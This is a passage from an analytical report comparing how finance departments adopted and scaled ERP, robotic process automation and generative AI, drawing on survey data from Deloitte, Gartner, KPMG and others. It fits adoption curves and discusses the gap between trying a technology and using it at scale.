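Large firms as a group adopted ERP faster than these timelines suggest. Poston and Grabski cite a 1998 estimate that 70% of the Fortune 1000, the largest American companies by revenue, had installed or were installing an ERP system. By 2002, according to Aral and colleagues, more than 75% of the thousand largest firms worldwide had SAP's package alone. Such figures can include firms that use a few modules at one site, and they also include firms still installing the system. Anyone who took the 70% as a sign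 of benefits in 1998 would therefore have been early by up to two and a half years.

The approach of the year 2000 may have hurried these firms. Many older programs stored years as two digits and would have treated 2000 as 1900. A firm could repair those programs or replace them with an ERP system that handled the date correctly. Installation took 21 months on average, so a firm that chose replacement had to start by about April 1998 to finish before 2000.

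If the deadline drove the spread, projects should bunch in the years before it. Of the 50 installations that Poston and Grabski dated, 3 began in 1993, 6 in 1994, 12 in 1995 and 19 in 1996. This rise is consistent with a rush, but also with the early part of an S-shaped curve, which doubles year after year with or without a deadline. Their sample included only projects that finished by the end of 1997, so it leaves out the last two years before the deadline, when a rush would have been strongest.

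Sales should also have fallen afterwards, and there is some sign they did. Hitt and colleagues cite a forecast that ERP licence and maintenance revenue would grow from $17.2 billion in 1998 to $24.3 billion in 2000. Aral and colleagues put the market at about $25 billion after it grew 14% in 2004, which implies about $22 billion in 2003, less than the forecast for 2000. Firms may have brought purchases forward to beat the year-2000 deadline, but the 2001 recession would also have reduced sales, and the two figures may not count the same revenue.

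In the 1998 survey of 62 companies, only 8% listed the year 2000 among the returns from ERP, while 55% listed better information. The question was about returns, however, and managers might not have counted an avoided breakdown as one. The year-2000 deadline probably brought some purchases forward, but projects were already multiplying in 1994 and 1995, when it was still years away. None of this evidence suggests that the deadline shortened installation.

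### Moving to S/4HANA

SAP's customers now face another deadline. In 2015 SAP released S/4HANA to succeed an older suite whose main program is ECC. According to Ovations' *SAP S/4HANA migration* (2026), mainstream maintenance of the older suite ends on 31 December 2027, and eligible customers can pay extra to extend it until the end of 2030. Companies could not pay to postpone the year 2000 deadline, and they can seldom pay to postpone regulatory ones.

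*ERP Migration and Transformation 2026* (Holland, 2026) reports a survey of 296 SAP users between December 2025 and March 2026, eleven years after S/4HANA's release. It found that 55% had deployed S/4HANA somewhere, but only 34% had completed the transition. Some of the rest were running old and new systems in parallel, had moved only one of several systems, or had built no more than a pilot. The 21-point difference is an assimilation gap among firms that have used ERP for years.

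Respondents to such surveys are probably keener than the average customer. Gartner's *SAP S/4HANA adoption reaches 39% of ECC customers by Q4 2024* (2025) gives the share that had bought a licence, which comes before any migration. Holland estimates that between 20,000 and 25,000 customers of SAP's earlier ERP systems still have no licence for the new one. DSAG (2026), the association of SAP users in the German-speaking countries, surveyed 198 member firms and found that 54% still used ECC or the older suite, down from 68% in 2024.

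In 2022, 29% of the 198 users surveyed by SAPinsider, which also published Holland's survey, were running S/4HANA. Moving from 29% to 55% in a little under four years triples the odds, which makes k in the logistic formula about 0.29. At that pace, the rise from 10% to 90% takes about 15 years and ends around the start of 2033, two years after the paid extension runs out. This estimate is rough because the samples are small and the formula does not account for a deadline. A further 35% of Holland's respondents said they would switch during 2026, more than double the share with such plans a year earlier. Holland doubts that firms can do this unless their projects are already under way, and expects the migration to last until the end of the decade and possibly beyond. Among the DSAG members still investing in ECC, 37% planned to switch by the end of 2027 and almost half by the end of 2030.

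Part of the delay comes from the difficulty of the work. *Only 15% of SAP Migrations Are on Time and on Budget* (Jones and Cadigan, 2026), by two analysts at the advisory firm ISG, reports that 58% of the migrations studied were both late and over budget and another 27% were one or the other. Natuvion (2026), which sells migration services, found in a survey of more than 1,100 executives and specialists that one migration in four goes to plan. Hitt and colleagues cite a 1998 estimate that at least 90% of ERP projects ended late or over budget. The measures differ, but these projects seem to have become only slightly more predictable in nearly thirty years. According to ISG, weak governance causes more of the delays than technical problems do.

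The other reason is that many customers see little to gain. A Gartner poll in June 2025, reported in ITdaily's *Six out of ten SAP migrations exceed budget and deadline*, found that four in ten ECC customers wanted to stay on the old system. Half of Holland's respondents with no plans to move said they couldn't make a case for the new system's value. A firm whose ledger already works has a good reason to wait, even without rules and sign-offs to slow it down. A forecaster who attributes the whole S/4HANA lag to institutional friction would overstate how long back offices take to adopt something they badly want.

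A deadline can also produce adoption without much impact. According to ITdaily, 34% of migrating firms carry their existing processes, data and code over to S/4HANA, 18% start from scratch, and about half mix the two. Jones and Cadigan found that most programmes aim to limit disruption, and that large companies' running costs rise by 3% after migration, mainly because they never fully switch off the old systems. Marlow could meet SAP's deadline by carrying over its existing processes and still have a clerk estimating the accrual.

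The migration now also affects how soon staff can use AI inside their main system. SAP's assistant, Joule, is the only generative AI built into the cloud version of S/4HANA, according to Holland, and firms that stay on ECC can't use it within ECC. Many of them already use AI from other suppliers. Of the DSAG members that had put AI to some use, 77% had other suppliers' AI products in production and 3% had SAP's, although some of those uses will be unrelated to accounting.

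## Wide trials and little scaled use in robotic process automation

Robotic process automation (RPA), unlike an ERP project, leaves a firm's existing programs in place, so finance departments had reason to expect faster results. The research and advisory firm Gartner (2018) told them that RPA could bring "significant business benefits on day one". By 2020 most organisations in the largest series of surveys had started to automate, but only about one in eight had more than 50 automations.

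### How a robot copies an invoice

Suppose Marlow Pumps has a purchasing program and a ledger that don't exchange data, so a clerk copies 600 invoices a month from one to the other. At four minutes each, that takes 40 hours. A developer can set up a robot to repeat the clerk's steps:

1. Log in to the purchasing program and open the next approved invoice.
2. Copy the supplier number, invoice number, date and amount.
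3. Open the ledger's entry form and paste each value into its box.
4. If the amount is above $25,000, send the entry to a supervisor. Otherwise, click "Post".
5. Return to step 1.

*The robots are ready. Are you?*, a report by the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte on a 2017 survey, lists actions of this kind and notes that developers have to teach robots "at the keystroke level". The ledger does not change, and staff in maintenance and purchasing do not have to work differently.

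The robot finds each box by a label or position that the developer recorded. If an update to the ledger splits the "Amount" box into "Net" and "Tax", a clerk would see the change and adapt, but the robot stops or, if it goes by position, types the full amount into the wrong box. A rule change is harder to notice because the robot keeps running. If Marlow lowers the approval limit to $10,000, the robot goes on posting $15,000 invoices without a supervisor's approval until a developer edits step 4. An invoice that no rule covers, such as one in euros, goes back to the clerk.

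One robot needs an occasional repair, but fifty robots that use the same ledger may all fail after an update. Advisers disagreed about how much this mattered. Gartner (2018) told controllers, who head companies' accounting departments, that RPA needs less upkeep than traditional technology, while Deloitte warned that firms must be able to adjust their robots as the underlying systems change.

Early results were good. Organisations past the pilot stage told Deloitte that RPA had paid for itself in 11.5 months on average, whereas ERP projects took 31 months to show any benefit. However, only 32 respondents answered some of Deloitte's questions about results, and 63% of those said implementation had been slower than they expected.

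### The gap between trying and scaling

Fichman and Kemerer (1999), in *The Illusory Diffusion of Innovation*, introduced the assimilation gap as the distance between two curves: the share of organisations that have acquired a technology by each date, and the share that have deployed it. They add, in a passage Swanson quotes in a review of this research, that the gap could in principle be measured between any two stages of adoption.

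Fichman and Kemerer applied the method to three technologies for software developers. They found moderate gaps for relational databases, which store data in linked tables, and for fourth-generation languages, which let programmers write shorter programs. The gap was very large for computer-aided software engineering tools, which are used to design and write programs. Fichman and Kemerer advise researchers to record when organisations deploy a technology as well as when they acquire it, and warn against judging a technology's future from its sales.

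Deloitte's surveys allow a rough comparison of the acquisition and deployment curves for RPA. The acquisition curve is the share of organisations that had started with RPA, and the deployment curve is the share with more than 50 robots or automations.

| Survey | Respondents | Started | More than 50 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 424 | 53% | 3% | 50 points |
| 2018 | over 500 | no comparable figure | 4% | |
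| May 2019 | 523 | 58% | 8% | 50 points |
| Mid-2020 | 441 | 73% | 13% | 60 points |
| 2021–22 | 479 | 71% | 13% | 58 points |

The 2018 result comes from Computer Weekly's *Robots in the workplace supported by 81% of business chiefs*, which also reports that 67% of organisations were introducing RPA. That article gives 49% for 2017, but Deloitte's own report gives 53%, so the two series don't match. The 2019 figures come from Deloitte's *Number of organisations scaling automation doubles in 2019* (2019), the 2020 figures from Deloitte's *Two thirds of business leaders used automation* (2020), and the 2021–22 figures from Consultancy.uk's *Companies turn to automation to enable remote working* (2022).

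"Started" is a generous label. In 2017 it included the 30% of respondents who had one to five robots or had only "investigated the opportunity", so some of them may have had no working robot. The total had risen eight points from a comparable 45% in Deloitte's survey of 143 organisations a year earlier. Seven of those points came from the group with five robots or fewer, and the share with more than five went from 22% to 23%.

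The share at scale rose from 3% in 2017 to 13% in 2020, which looks like the early part of an S-curve. A logistic curve through those two points has a k of 0.56 and reaches about 26% by the end of 2021. The 2021–22 survey found 13% again, though Deloitte's text for that year puts the number at scale at double the 2018 level, which would mean about 8%. On either figure growth had stopped, at least for the time being, so a forecaster who fitted the curve in 2020 would have overestimated scaled use by a factor of two to three within eighteen months.

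All the samples lean towards organisations that favour automation. Deloitte sells automation services, and in 2017 it recruited respondents through an open online invitation, which people already using robots are more likely to accept. A fifth of the executives in 2020 and 19% in 2021–22 were heads of automation, a post that exists only in firms that have already started automating. Deloitte surveyed different people each time, and the share from the Americas rose from 21% to 47% between the last two surveys, so a change of two or three points means little. The surveys also covered many industries and departments, and only 19% of the 2020 respondents were finance chiefs or finance directors.

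The threshold of 50 creates a bias in the other direction, because a small firm can use RPA fully with fewer robots. Deloitte describes a retail bank where about 150 robots did the work of at least 400 people, and a competitor that needed about 500 because it had planned them less well. If robots could take over 20% of the work of Marlow's 200 back-office staff, the average that Deloitte's respondents estimated for their own operations, they would do the work of 40 people. That would take about 15 robots at the first bank's rate and 50 at the competitor's, so Marlow could automate everything that suits RPA and still fall short of "more than 50". The unit also changed, from robots in 2017 to "automations" in 2019, which included machine learning, so part of the rise to 13% may reflect the wording.

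### Forecasts and what followed

In 2017 Deloitte expected RPA to reach near-universal adoption within five years if it kept spreading at the same pace. In its survey that year, 53% of respondents had started using RPA and another 19% planned to adopt it within two years, which would have brought the total to 72% by September 2019. The total was 58% in May 2019. It reached 73% in mid-2020, less than a year late, but by then Deloitte was also counting other kinds of automation, and the pandemic had pushed firms to automate.

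Gartner (2021) similarly forecast that the share of organisations using RPA would grow from 55% in 2019 to 90% by 2022. The table below compares these forecasts with the nearest Deloitte survey. In the table, "near-universal" means 93%, the figure Deloitte described that way in 2020.

| Forecast | Predicted | Nearest result | Share of the predicted rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents' own plans, 2017 | 53% to 72% by late 2019 | 58% in May 2019 | 5 of 19 points |
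| Deloitte, 2017 | 53% to about 93% by 2022 | 71% in 2021–22 | 18 of 40 points |
| Gartner, 2021 | 55% to 90% by 2022 | 71% in 2021–22 | 16 of 35 points |

Between a quarter and a half of the predicted growth had happened by about the forecast date. Even that overstates how accurate the forecasts were, because the 71% covers any automation technology, not just robotic process automation.

Deloitte's figures for RPA adoption seem to cover only respondents whose firms had started automating, which makes adoption look higher than it was. Deloitte reported in 2020 that 78% of respondents had implemented RPA, although only 73% had any automation at all. In that year's full report, *Automation with intelligence*, the chart with the 78% has a base of 320 people, exactly the number who had started automating. If the 78% applies only to them, 57% of all 441 respondents had RPA. The next edition reports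 74% and uses a base of 341 for its charts on results. If the 74% has that base too, about 53% of the 479 respondents used RPA. The 2020 forecast that 93% of businesses would use robots by 2023 also appears to leave out firms that had not started automating, which were the least likely to adopt.

Gartner made a bolder forecast for finance departments. In 2018 it found that 19% of controllers used RPA and expected 73% to do so by 2020. That growth requires a k of 1.22, about four times the 0.31 at which Deloitte's "started" share grew between 2017 and 2020. At Deloitte's rate, 19% would have grown to about 30% in two years. Deloitte's share at scale grew faster, with a k of 0.56, but even that rate would have produced only 42%. Controllers may have adopted RPA faster than other managers, because finance is a common place to begin with it, but both Deloitte rates are less than half of what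 Gartner's forecast required.

Gartner (2019) found that 88% of controllers expected to implement RPA by the following year. Its 2021 and 2022 releases on RPA in finance don't report how many controllers were using it in 2020, so the forecast can't be tested directly. The indirect evidence is mixed. In 2021, Gartner described most finance departments as moving from testing to full adoption. But when Gartner (2020) surveyed 173 chief financial officers in October 2020, RPA was still on their list of priorities for 2021, and most weren't confident of meeting their main digital goals. An undated Gartner page, *Robotic Process Automation (RPA) in Finance*, puts about 80% of finance leaders in a single group that has implemented RPA or is "planning to implement" it, so the figure doesn't show how many carried out their plans.

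The same uncertainty applies to artificial intelligence. Gartner's *27 Percent of Finance Departments Expect to Deploy Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reports a survey of more than 400 organisations, in which 27% of finance departments expected to deploy AI by 2020. Gartner's analyst said such expectations "may be unrealistic for many" because few planning programs had AI built in, and that most organisations wouldn't be using it meaningfully by then. Gartner's later surveys found that 37% of finance departments were using AI in 2023, so the share had passed 27% by then, possibly years later than expected.

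One reason for the overshoot is that many departments planned to buy robots before they had the digital data the robots needed. Bain & Company surveyed about 500 finance executives and professionals in the United States, Britain and Germany and found that 55% didn't use basic tools for paying suppliers, such as software that turns a scanned invoice into text. Of those, 66% (36% of the whole sample) planned to invest in RPA. A robot can't copy an amount from a paper invoice, so these departments had to digitize their invoices first.

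### Why firms stopped at a few robots

The most common reason for not scaling up was that firms did the same job in too many different ways. In Deloitte's 2018 survey, a third of organisations blamed fragmented processes and 17% blamed the lack of a clear strategy. In *Organisations are getting closer to their digital ideal*, Deloitte's report on its 2021–22 survey, fragmentation was the main barrier for the fourth survey running, and 41% of organisations still had no company-wide strategy for automation. If three of Marlow's sites code repairs differently, the developer has to write three sets of rules or persuade the sites to agree on one, and getting sites to agree is also what made ERP slow.

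Exceptions and judgement also limited what robots could do. Gartner (2022) surveyed 400 finance leaders in December 2021 and concluded that RPA had yet to deliver high value to finance departments, partly because their work is "exception-heavy". It recommends finding more work that suits robots through process mining, which uses system logs to reconstruct how staff actually carry out a task.

The average payback period in Deloitte's surveys also lengthened, from 13.4 months in 2020 to 17.1 months in 2021–22. Deloitte attributes this to larger investments. Payback would also slow if firms automated their simplest, highest-volume tasks first, because the remaining tasks would save fewer hours for the same amount of programming. More than half of the organisations hadn't calculated their savings, which makes it hard to justify further spending to a finance director.

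Controls also held some firms back. Gartner reported in 2021 that some organisations used only about 30% of their robots' capacity because their controls were too burdensome. Many of these controls enforce the segregation of duties, which means, for example, that no one person can both add a supplier and pay it. A robot with both permissions would let a dishonest employee get round the rule, so some firms dedicate a robot to each process. Marlow's invoice robot might then work for an hour each night and stand idle the rest of the day. Staff also had to check how each proposed robot would affect the controls covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Gartner advised firms to separate the duties of the people who build, supervise and own the robots, let each robot run several processes, and send specialists only the proposals that affect those controls. If that advice is right, firms could have removed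 much of this delay without a change in the law.

Institutional friction therefore explains part of the gap between trials and scaled use, but probably less than untidy processes and the limits of rule-following software do. Its effect is clearest in financial reporting. In 2019 Gartner interviewed more than 150 controllers and other accounting leaders and found that only 29% of finance departments with RPA used it for this purpose. These leaders hesitated to remove human judgement, saw little financial return, and feared that a robot's failure on an unusual case could lead to a misstatement or a missed deadline. They wanted to standardise the process before automating it. An officer at Marlow who may have to certify the accounts has good reason to want the same.

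Gartner thought finance departments were giving up a large saving, 25,000 hours a year for a department of 40 accountants. That figure needs caution because it is 30% of the roughly 83,000 hours that 40 people work in a year, and Gartner describes 30% as the most that avoidable rework can take up. Robots would save the full amount only if they prevented all avoidable rework in a department with the highest rate.

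### Robots alongside AI agents

RPA has survived, but it did not take over the back office. UiPath, one of the largest RPA vendors, had $1.998 billion in annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its subscriptions) at the end of October 2026, according to *UiPath ARR to pass $2B as AI needs ‘exactness, governance, and trust’* (Dina, 2026). That was 12% more than the $1.782 billion UiPath reported a year earlier, when it was already calling itself a leader in "agentic automation", meaning AI agents that work alongside its robots. The revenue figures combine the two, so we can't tell from them how much of the growth came from robots that follow fixed rules. They also measure what customers have bought, and Fichman and Kemerer warned against using that evidence alone.

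## How widely and how deeply generative AI is used in finance, audit and compliance

Accountants began using chatbots on their own initiative, much as they had bought VisiCalc, while their departments ran pilots and signed contracts for generative AI, as they had done with RPA. In 2026, 83% of the working chartered accountants in an international survey used AI every week, about three-quarters of large firms' finance departments reported active use, and 29% of those departments said they were scaling generative AI. Most surveyors ask about "AI" in general, which includes older software that learns to flag odd payments, rather than about generative AI alone.

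### Individual accountants

Ipsos surveyed 2,925 members and students of 12 accountancy institutes between 18 June and 14 September 2026 for Chartered Accountants Worldwide, a group of such institutes. According to Business Quarter's *Accountants embrace AI as training lags* (2026), 83% of 2,334 working accountants used AI at least once a week, including 41% who used it daily, and 43% of 2,789 respondents had received AI training through their employer. That makes about 1,940 weekly users and 1,200 trained respondents, so at least three in ten weekly users had no AI training from their employer.

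Ipsos ran an earlier survey for the same group between September and December 2024. Chartered Accountants Worldwide's *AI and the Future of the Global Chartered Accountancy Profession* (2025) charts how often respondents used AI, and the shares for weekly use or more add up to about 55%. Among respondents aged 18 to 24 the figure was 83%, which working accountants of all ages reached less than two years later.

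A logistic curve through 55% and 83% has a growth rate (k) of 0.78 and a midpoint in July 2024, about twenty months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It would pass 90% in about May 2027. But it also implies that 10% of accountants were using AI by September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT existed. Some of those surveyed were using other kinds of AI, such as features built into accounting software, and chatbots probably spread faster at first than a logistic curve allows. A Gompertz curve, which rises quickly early on and levels off slowly, may fit better.

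The accountants who responded were probably keener on AI than their colleagues. In 2024 the institutes invited members by email and social media with an open link, and Ipsos set no quotas for age, country or employer. More than a quarter of the respondents lived in Pakistan or Nigeria. Chartered Accountants Worldwide warned that the percentages describe the respondents, not the profession. The list of institutes also changed between the surveys, so some of the 28-point rise may come from a different mix of people.

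The 2024 survey gives the better picture of what accountants did with these tools. Among those who used AI at least monthly, 70% used public chatbots such as ChatGPT. General productivity was the most common purpose, at 43% of AI users, compared with 29% for reconciling accounts and 28% for financial reporting. Most use was therefore outside the steps of a monthly close. Individuals drove this use with generic tools, and their employers had not fully caught up by 2026. Umesh (2026), in *AI gives chartered accountants more time for strategic work, study finds*, reports that 54% of respondents to the newer survey called their organisation's adoption ad hoc or emerging.

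### Finance departments after the 2025 plateau

In Gartner's annual survey of finance leaders, the share who said their department used AI was 37% in 2023, 58% in 2024 and 59% in 2025 (Gartner, 2025). The 2025 survey had 183 respondents, which gives a margin of error of about seven points either way, and the 2024 figure has its own margin. Use could therefore have grown by several points between 2024 and 2025 without the surveys detecting it. Still, growth clearly slowed, since the share would have been about 76% by mid-2025 if the odds of using AI had kept rising at the same rate as between 2023 and 2024.

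The other 41% in 2025 consisted of 16% that had no plans to implement AI in the coming year and 25% that were unsure how to get from planning to a pilot. Departments that were only running a pilot fit neither group, so Gartner's "use" must include them.

Three surveys from 2026 suggest that the plateau didn't last:

- KPMG (2026), the accounting and consulting firm, surveyed 1,013 senior leaders in 20 countries in March and found active use of AI in 75% of finance functions, up from 30% in 2024.
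- The consulting firm Protiviti put the share of finance organisations employing AI at 77%, as reported by O'Bannon (2026), in *AI Forecasting Jumps Among CFOs, But ROI Remains Elusive*.
- In a survey of 431 finance executives described in WICPA's *Most midsized companies now use AI for financial planning, survey finds* (2026), a page from the Wisconsin accountancy institute, 86% said they were actively using AI tools.

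None of these surveys continues Gartner's series. Gartner (2026) surveyed 204 finance leaders in March, but its release gives no adoption share comparable with the earlier 59%. Differing definitions don't explain the gap between Gartner's 59% and KPMG's 75%. KPMG's figure combines the 38% of departments that were "deploying" AI with the 37% that were "scaling" it, and leaves out another 17% that were piloting it. Including pilots, as Gartner seems to, would raise KPMG's figure to 92%. Finance departments are unlikely to have gone from 59% to 92% in nine months, so differences in who answered must explain much of the gap.

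KPMG's reported doubling of adoption in two years also overstates the growth. Its 2024 research covered only financial reporting, while its 2026 survey covered the whole finance function, and KPMG calls the two only "directionally comparable". A department that used AI for budgets but not for reporting could have counted as an adopter in 2026 but not in 2024. The safest reading is that adoption rose again after mid-2025, by an amount nobody has measured consistently. A forecast that treated the flat 2025 result as the top of the S-curve would have been wrong within a year.

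Gartner forecast that 90% of finance teams would deploy at least one AI-enabled technology by 2026, according to Business Chief's *Nearly 60% of Finance Teams Now Using AI*. By KPMG's figures, the forecast was correct if pilots count as deployments and 15 points too high if they don't. Either way, it was probably more accurate than Gartner's forecast for RPA in finance.

Internal audit departments report even wider use. Gartner (2026) polled audit leaders during a webinar and found that 93% had some level of AI use and 60% had no formal AI strategy. People who attend webinars about audit technology are not a random sample, and "some level" would include a team in which one person summarises documents with a chatbot.

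### Why the surveys disagree

In 2024, Gartner found AI in 58% of finance departments and KPMG found it in 30%. The gap between the two surveys was larger than the growth Gartner measured from 2023 to 2024.

Wording accounts for part of this. Marlow's finance director, whose staff use an assistant for an hour and a half a week, could truthfully tell one surveyor that her department has "some level" of AI use and another that it is "deploying" AI, but she would have to tell a third that it hasn't scaled AI. Surveys of scaled use have the same problem. Gartner (2026) surveyed 1,303 people between January and April 2026 and concluded that 22% of organisations had scaled AI across several business units or put AI first in how they work. McKinsey found that 44% of respondents described AI as scaling across their enterprise. TechInformed cautions that the two figures aren't directly comparable,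 and a firm can spend years scaling AI before it has finished.

The samples also differ in firm size. KPMG included only organisations with revenue of at least $250 million, or $500 million in the United States, and says that technology and financial services companies are over-represented. Gartner's survey of whole organisations had a minimum of $50 million. Marlow, which spends $20 million a year on its back office, might be large enough for both surveys, but a small manufacturer with four bookkeepers would be too small for either. The high figures for finance departments are therefore weak evidence about the many bookkeepers who work in small firms.

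Most of the sponsors also have something to sell. KPMG's report ends with its services for governing AI and reorganising finance departments, Protiviti advises companies on similar projects, and Gartner sells research to finance chiefs. Such firms benefit if clients believe that nearly everyone else has adopted AI, and also if clients believe that most adopters are doing it badly. Many of the headlines make both claims. The audit poll paired 93% use with 60% lacking a strategy, and *AI Use in Accounting Firms Surges 78%* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that 63% of the accounting firms using AI have no formal security or usage policy. These figures may still be accurate, but the sponsors' results are more credible when they go against their commercial interest, as when Gartner reported that adoption had stalled in 2025.

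### From first use to scaled use

KPMG asked respondents which stage their finance function had reached, separately for AI of any kind, generative AI and agents. The last two stages applied only to agents.

| Stage, March 2026 | AI of any kind | Generative AI | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 8% | 10% | 12% |
| Piloting | 17% | 24% | 14% |
| Deploying | 38% | 35% | 18% |
| Scaling | 37% | 29% | 22% |
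| Orchestrating agents | | | 19% |
| Developing multi-agent systems | | | 12% |

Generative AI had reached at least the pilot stage in 88% of departments, and 29% were scaling it. The assimilation gap between the two is 59 points, almost the same as the 60 points for RPA in 2020. If pilots don't count as adoption, the gap shrinks to 35 points.

Respondents judged their own stage, and their answers about agents are hard to believe. 53% put themselves at scaling or beyond with agents, against 29% with generative AI. In practice an AI agent runs on a generative model, so a department can't be further along with agents than with generative AI. Some may have counted a single agent in production, or rule-following robots that a vendor now markets as agents. In the survey that WICPA describes, 34% of executives said they had fully integrated AI agents across financial planning and analysis. That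 is hard to reconcile with Gartner's finding that 22% of organisations had scaled AI of any kind beyond one unit. The 29% for generative AI is better treated as an upper limit on scaled use than as an estimate.

Gartner's own figures start much lower. In June 2023, 61% of finance functions had no plans for AI or were still planning, and only 9% were "scaling and using" it (Gartner, 2023). Accounting Today's *AI dreams running into AI realities, says survey* quotes a later Gartner report in which 20% of finance organisations had AI in production and 6% were extending it to more users. The article is undated, but its 66% figure for optimism among finance chiefs matches Gartner's 2024 survey. If the other figures also come from that survey, about a third of the departments that "used" AI in 2024 had it in production, and about a tenth were extending it.

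Even among departments with AI in production, most applied it to a few tasks. Of those that had adopted AI by 2025, 49% used it to organise and retrieve information, 37% to automate payments to suppliers, and 34% to detect errors and anomalies. As 59% of finance departments had adopted AI, these shares equal 29%, 22% and 20% of all finance departments. Automating supplier payments may not involve generative AI, since software has long been able to read scanned invoices.

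By 2026 forecasting and planning had become the most common uses of AI. KPMG found that 76% of organisations used AI in financial planning, and Protiviti's respondents put forecasting first. Forecasts are separate from the ledger, so analysts can use AI for them without changing the record that auditors will test, as accountants did with the first spreadsheets.

Staff habits also limit scaled use. According to a Gartner report quoted in Accounting Today, 60% of finance staff tend to do manual work on processes that software has mostly or fully automated, because they distrust the technology or prefer the old way. If Marlow's assistant drafts all the accruals and the clerk still works each one out on her own spreadsheet, a surveyor would count the process as automated even though the department was doing the work twice.

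AI projects in finance nevertheless seem to deliver benefits sooner than ERP projects did. Gibson (2026), in *CFOs must take a more disciplined approach to finance AI investment*, reports a Gartner survey of 160 senior finance leaders conducted between January and April 2026. Data extraction, automating payments and receipts, and report writing generally delivered returns within nine or ten months. More complex work, such as forecasting, took longer. The simpler uses delivered returns about as fast as RPA did in Deloitte's early survey, and in about a third of the time that ERP took. As with ERP, though, the average may leave out projects that never delivered anything.

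In Gartner's March 2026 survey, 63% of finance leaders said that AI implementation in 2025 had been slower than they expected, the same share that told Deloitte this about RPA in 2017. In 2025 Gartner listed weak technical skills and poor data as the main obstacles. By 2026 tools that write code on request had made specialists less of a constraint, and Gartner ranked low AI literacy among ordinary finance staff first. This is consistent with only 43% of accountants having received AI training from their employers.

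### Audit firms

Outside auditors have used automated tools for longer than most of their clients' finance departments have used chatbots, but regulators know little about what effect the tools have had. In June 2025 the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), published a review of six large firms: Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC, BDO and Forvis Mazars. Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI's impact on audit quality* reports that all six had built AI into their audits. KPMG's software scored millions of transactions to pick out unusual ones, and Deloitte's helped auditors read board minutes and complex contracts.

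The firms counted how often auditors used the tools, usually to manage licences or the rollout. Only one, which the FRC didn't name, had set measures for whether the tools improved audits. The FRC wanted such measures because it expected a benefit only where the tools gave reliable results and auditors used them routinely and as intended. A log of licences can't show whether either condition is met. For example, an auditor at Marlow might open the transaction scorer, ignore its ranking and test the same thirty entries as last year, and the firm would still count the audit as one that used AI.

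The review noted the firms' use of generative AI but left it out of scope, so it can't support claims about chatbots or agents in audits. Later evidence comes mainly from the firms themselves. KPMG's head of audit quality in the UK told Accountancy Age that the firm wanted to put AI "in the hands of every auditor" on every engagement and was close to doing so. KPMG's 2026 report describes Clara, the firm's audit platform, as including generative tools for planning, risk assessment and documentation, but doesn't give the number of audits in which agents tested entries or controls. These statements show wide access to the tools, which is adoption in the narrowest sense. Scaled use would require auditors to rely on the results for most of the work the tools are suited to.

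### Compliance departments

AI use in compliance is harder to measure than in finance or audit, because surveys often group compliance with other work. Gartner's comparison of departments, as Accounting Today reports it, puts legal, risk and compliance staff in one category. Gartner says legal teams had lagged in using AI partly because tasks such as reviewing contracts require so much monitoring and rework.

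*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) used an automated classifier to sort 8.7 million messages from 973 organisations into 60 kinds of task. The messages came from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to organisations. Legal and regulatory work was among the tasks that reached the most users, but it made up a much smaller share of the messages. Executives were more likely than other staff to use the chatbot for it. This pattern suggests many people asking an occasional question about a rule, rather than compliance teams putting their daily caseload through AI.

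Neither source covers checking customers and payments for signs of money laundering, the largest routine job in a bank's compliance department. Banks generally do this in dedicated systems. The ChatGPT Enterprise records exclude applications that companies build on OpenAI's models, so a bank could use an agent to draft all its reports on suspicious payments and none of that use would appear in the data. Low use of the chatbot by compliance staff would therefore be poor evidence that their department does little with AI.

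### Engineers and finance staff in usage records

In the ChatGPT Enterprise study, Chatterji and colleagues also linked usage to job titles at 1,764 organisations six months after each adopted the product, using records up to March 2026. Engineers and other technical staff made up about 11% of weekly active users at the average firm. Finance and accounting staff made up about 5%, the same as marketing and communications and slightly more than sales.

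These shares don't show that finance staff are half as likely as engineers to use AI, because the researchers don't know how many people each firm employs in each role. If Marlow had 50 engineers and 25 accountants, and everyone used the chatbot, there would still be twice as many engineers among the users. As a rough check, accountants, auditors and bookkeeping clerks were about 1.8% of all American workers in 2025. At 5% of users they are well represented, although the firms that buy ChatGPT Enterprise have more office workers than the average employer. The true share could be higher, because many users had no usable job title.

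The comparison probably understates AI use among engineers, because many programmers use separate coding tools from other companies, which the records leave out. Accountants also use AI that the records miss, such as the assistants inside their accounting software, but they have had fewer tools that carry out a whole task. All five researchers either work for OpenAI or did this study as its paid contractors, so the company had an interest in the result. Still, the records are a better measure of behaviour than an executive's memory.

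Use has also deepened more than adoption surveys can show. Between June 2025 and March 2026, the amount of text that ChatGPT Enterprise produced grew about sevenfold across all customers and about fourfold among firms that already had it in June 2025. Those firms would have answered "yes" at both dates if a survey had asked whether they used AI. Longer answers from newer models may account for some of the growth, and the records don't show how much of it happened in finance departments.

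The closest comparison to customer service in these sources is the IT help desk, which answers questions from a firm's own staff. In Gartner's 2026 survey of whole organisations, 54% of leaders said they were pursuing AI in IT to automate the help desk, and 44% to write and revise code. In June 2023, 9% of finance departments were scaling and using AI, compared with 20% of other support departments, including IT, legal and human resources. Gartner's later figures for finance are based on different questions, so they can't show how much of that gap has closed.

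### Four technologies by years since release

The table below compares generative AI with the three earlier technologies. The spreadsheet figures come from Brancheau and Wetherbe, the ERP figures from Poston and Grabski and from Holland, and the RPA figures from Deloitte. The generative AI rows use the Ipsos survey that Business Quarter reported and KPMG's ladder. The starting dates are partly a matter of choice. SAP had American customers by 1986, but most large firms bought ERP in the 1990s, and vendors began using the name RPA around 2012 for a kind of software that already existed.

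| Technology and starting date | Who was counted | Years since start | Adoption | Scaled use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet, 1979 | Finance professionals in large firms | under 11 | at least half | no figure |
| ERP, by 1986 | Largest US companies | 12 or more | 70%, including unfinished installations | no figure |
| ERP, S/4HANA, 2015 | Organisations using SAP | 11 | 55% | 34% had completed the transition |
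| RPA, about 2012 | Organisations, all departments | about 8 | 73% had started automating | 13% had more than 50 automations |
| Generative AI, November 2022 | Chartered accountants | 3.7 | 83% weekly, any AI | no figure |
| Generative AI, November 2022 | Finance departments of large firms | 3.3 | 88%, or 64% without pilots | 29% at the scaling stage |

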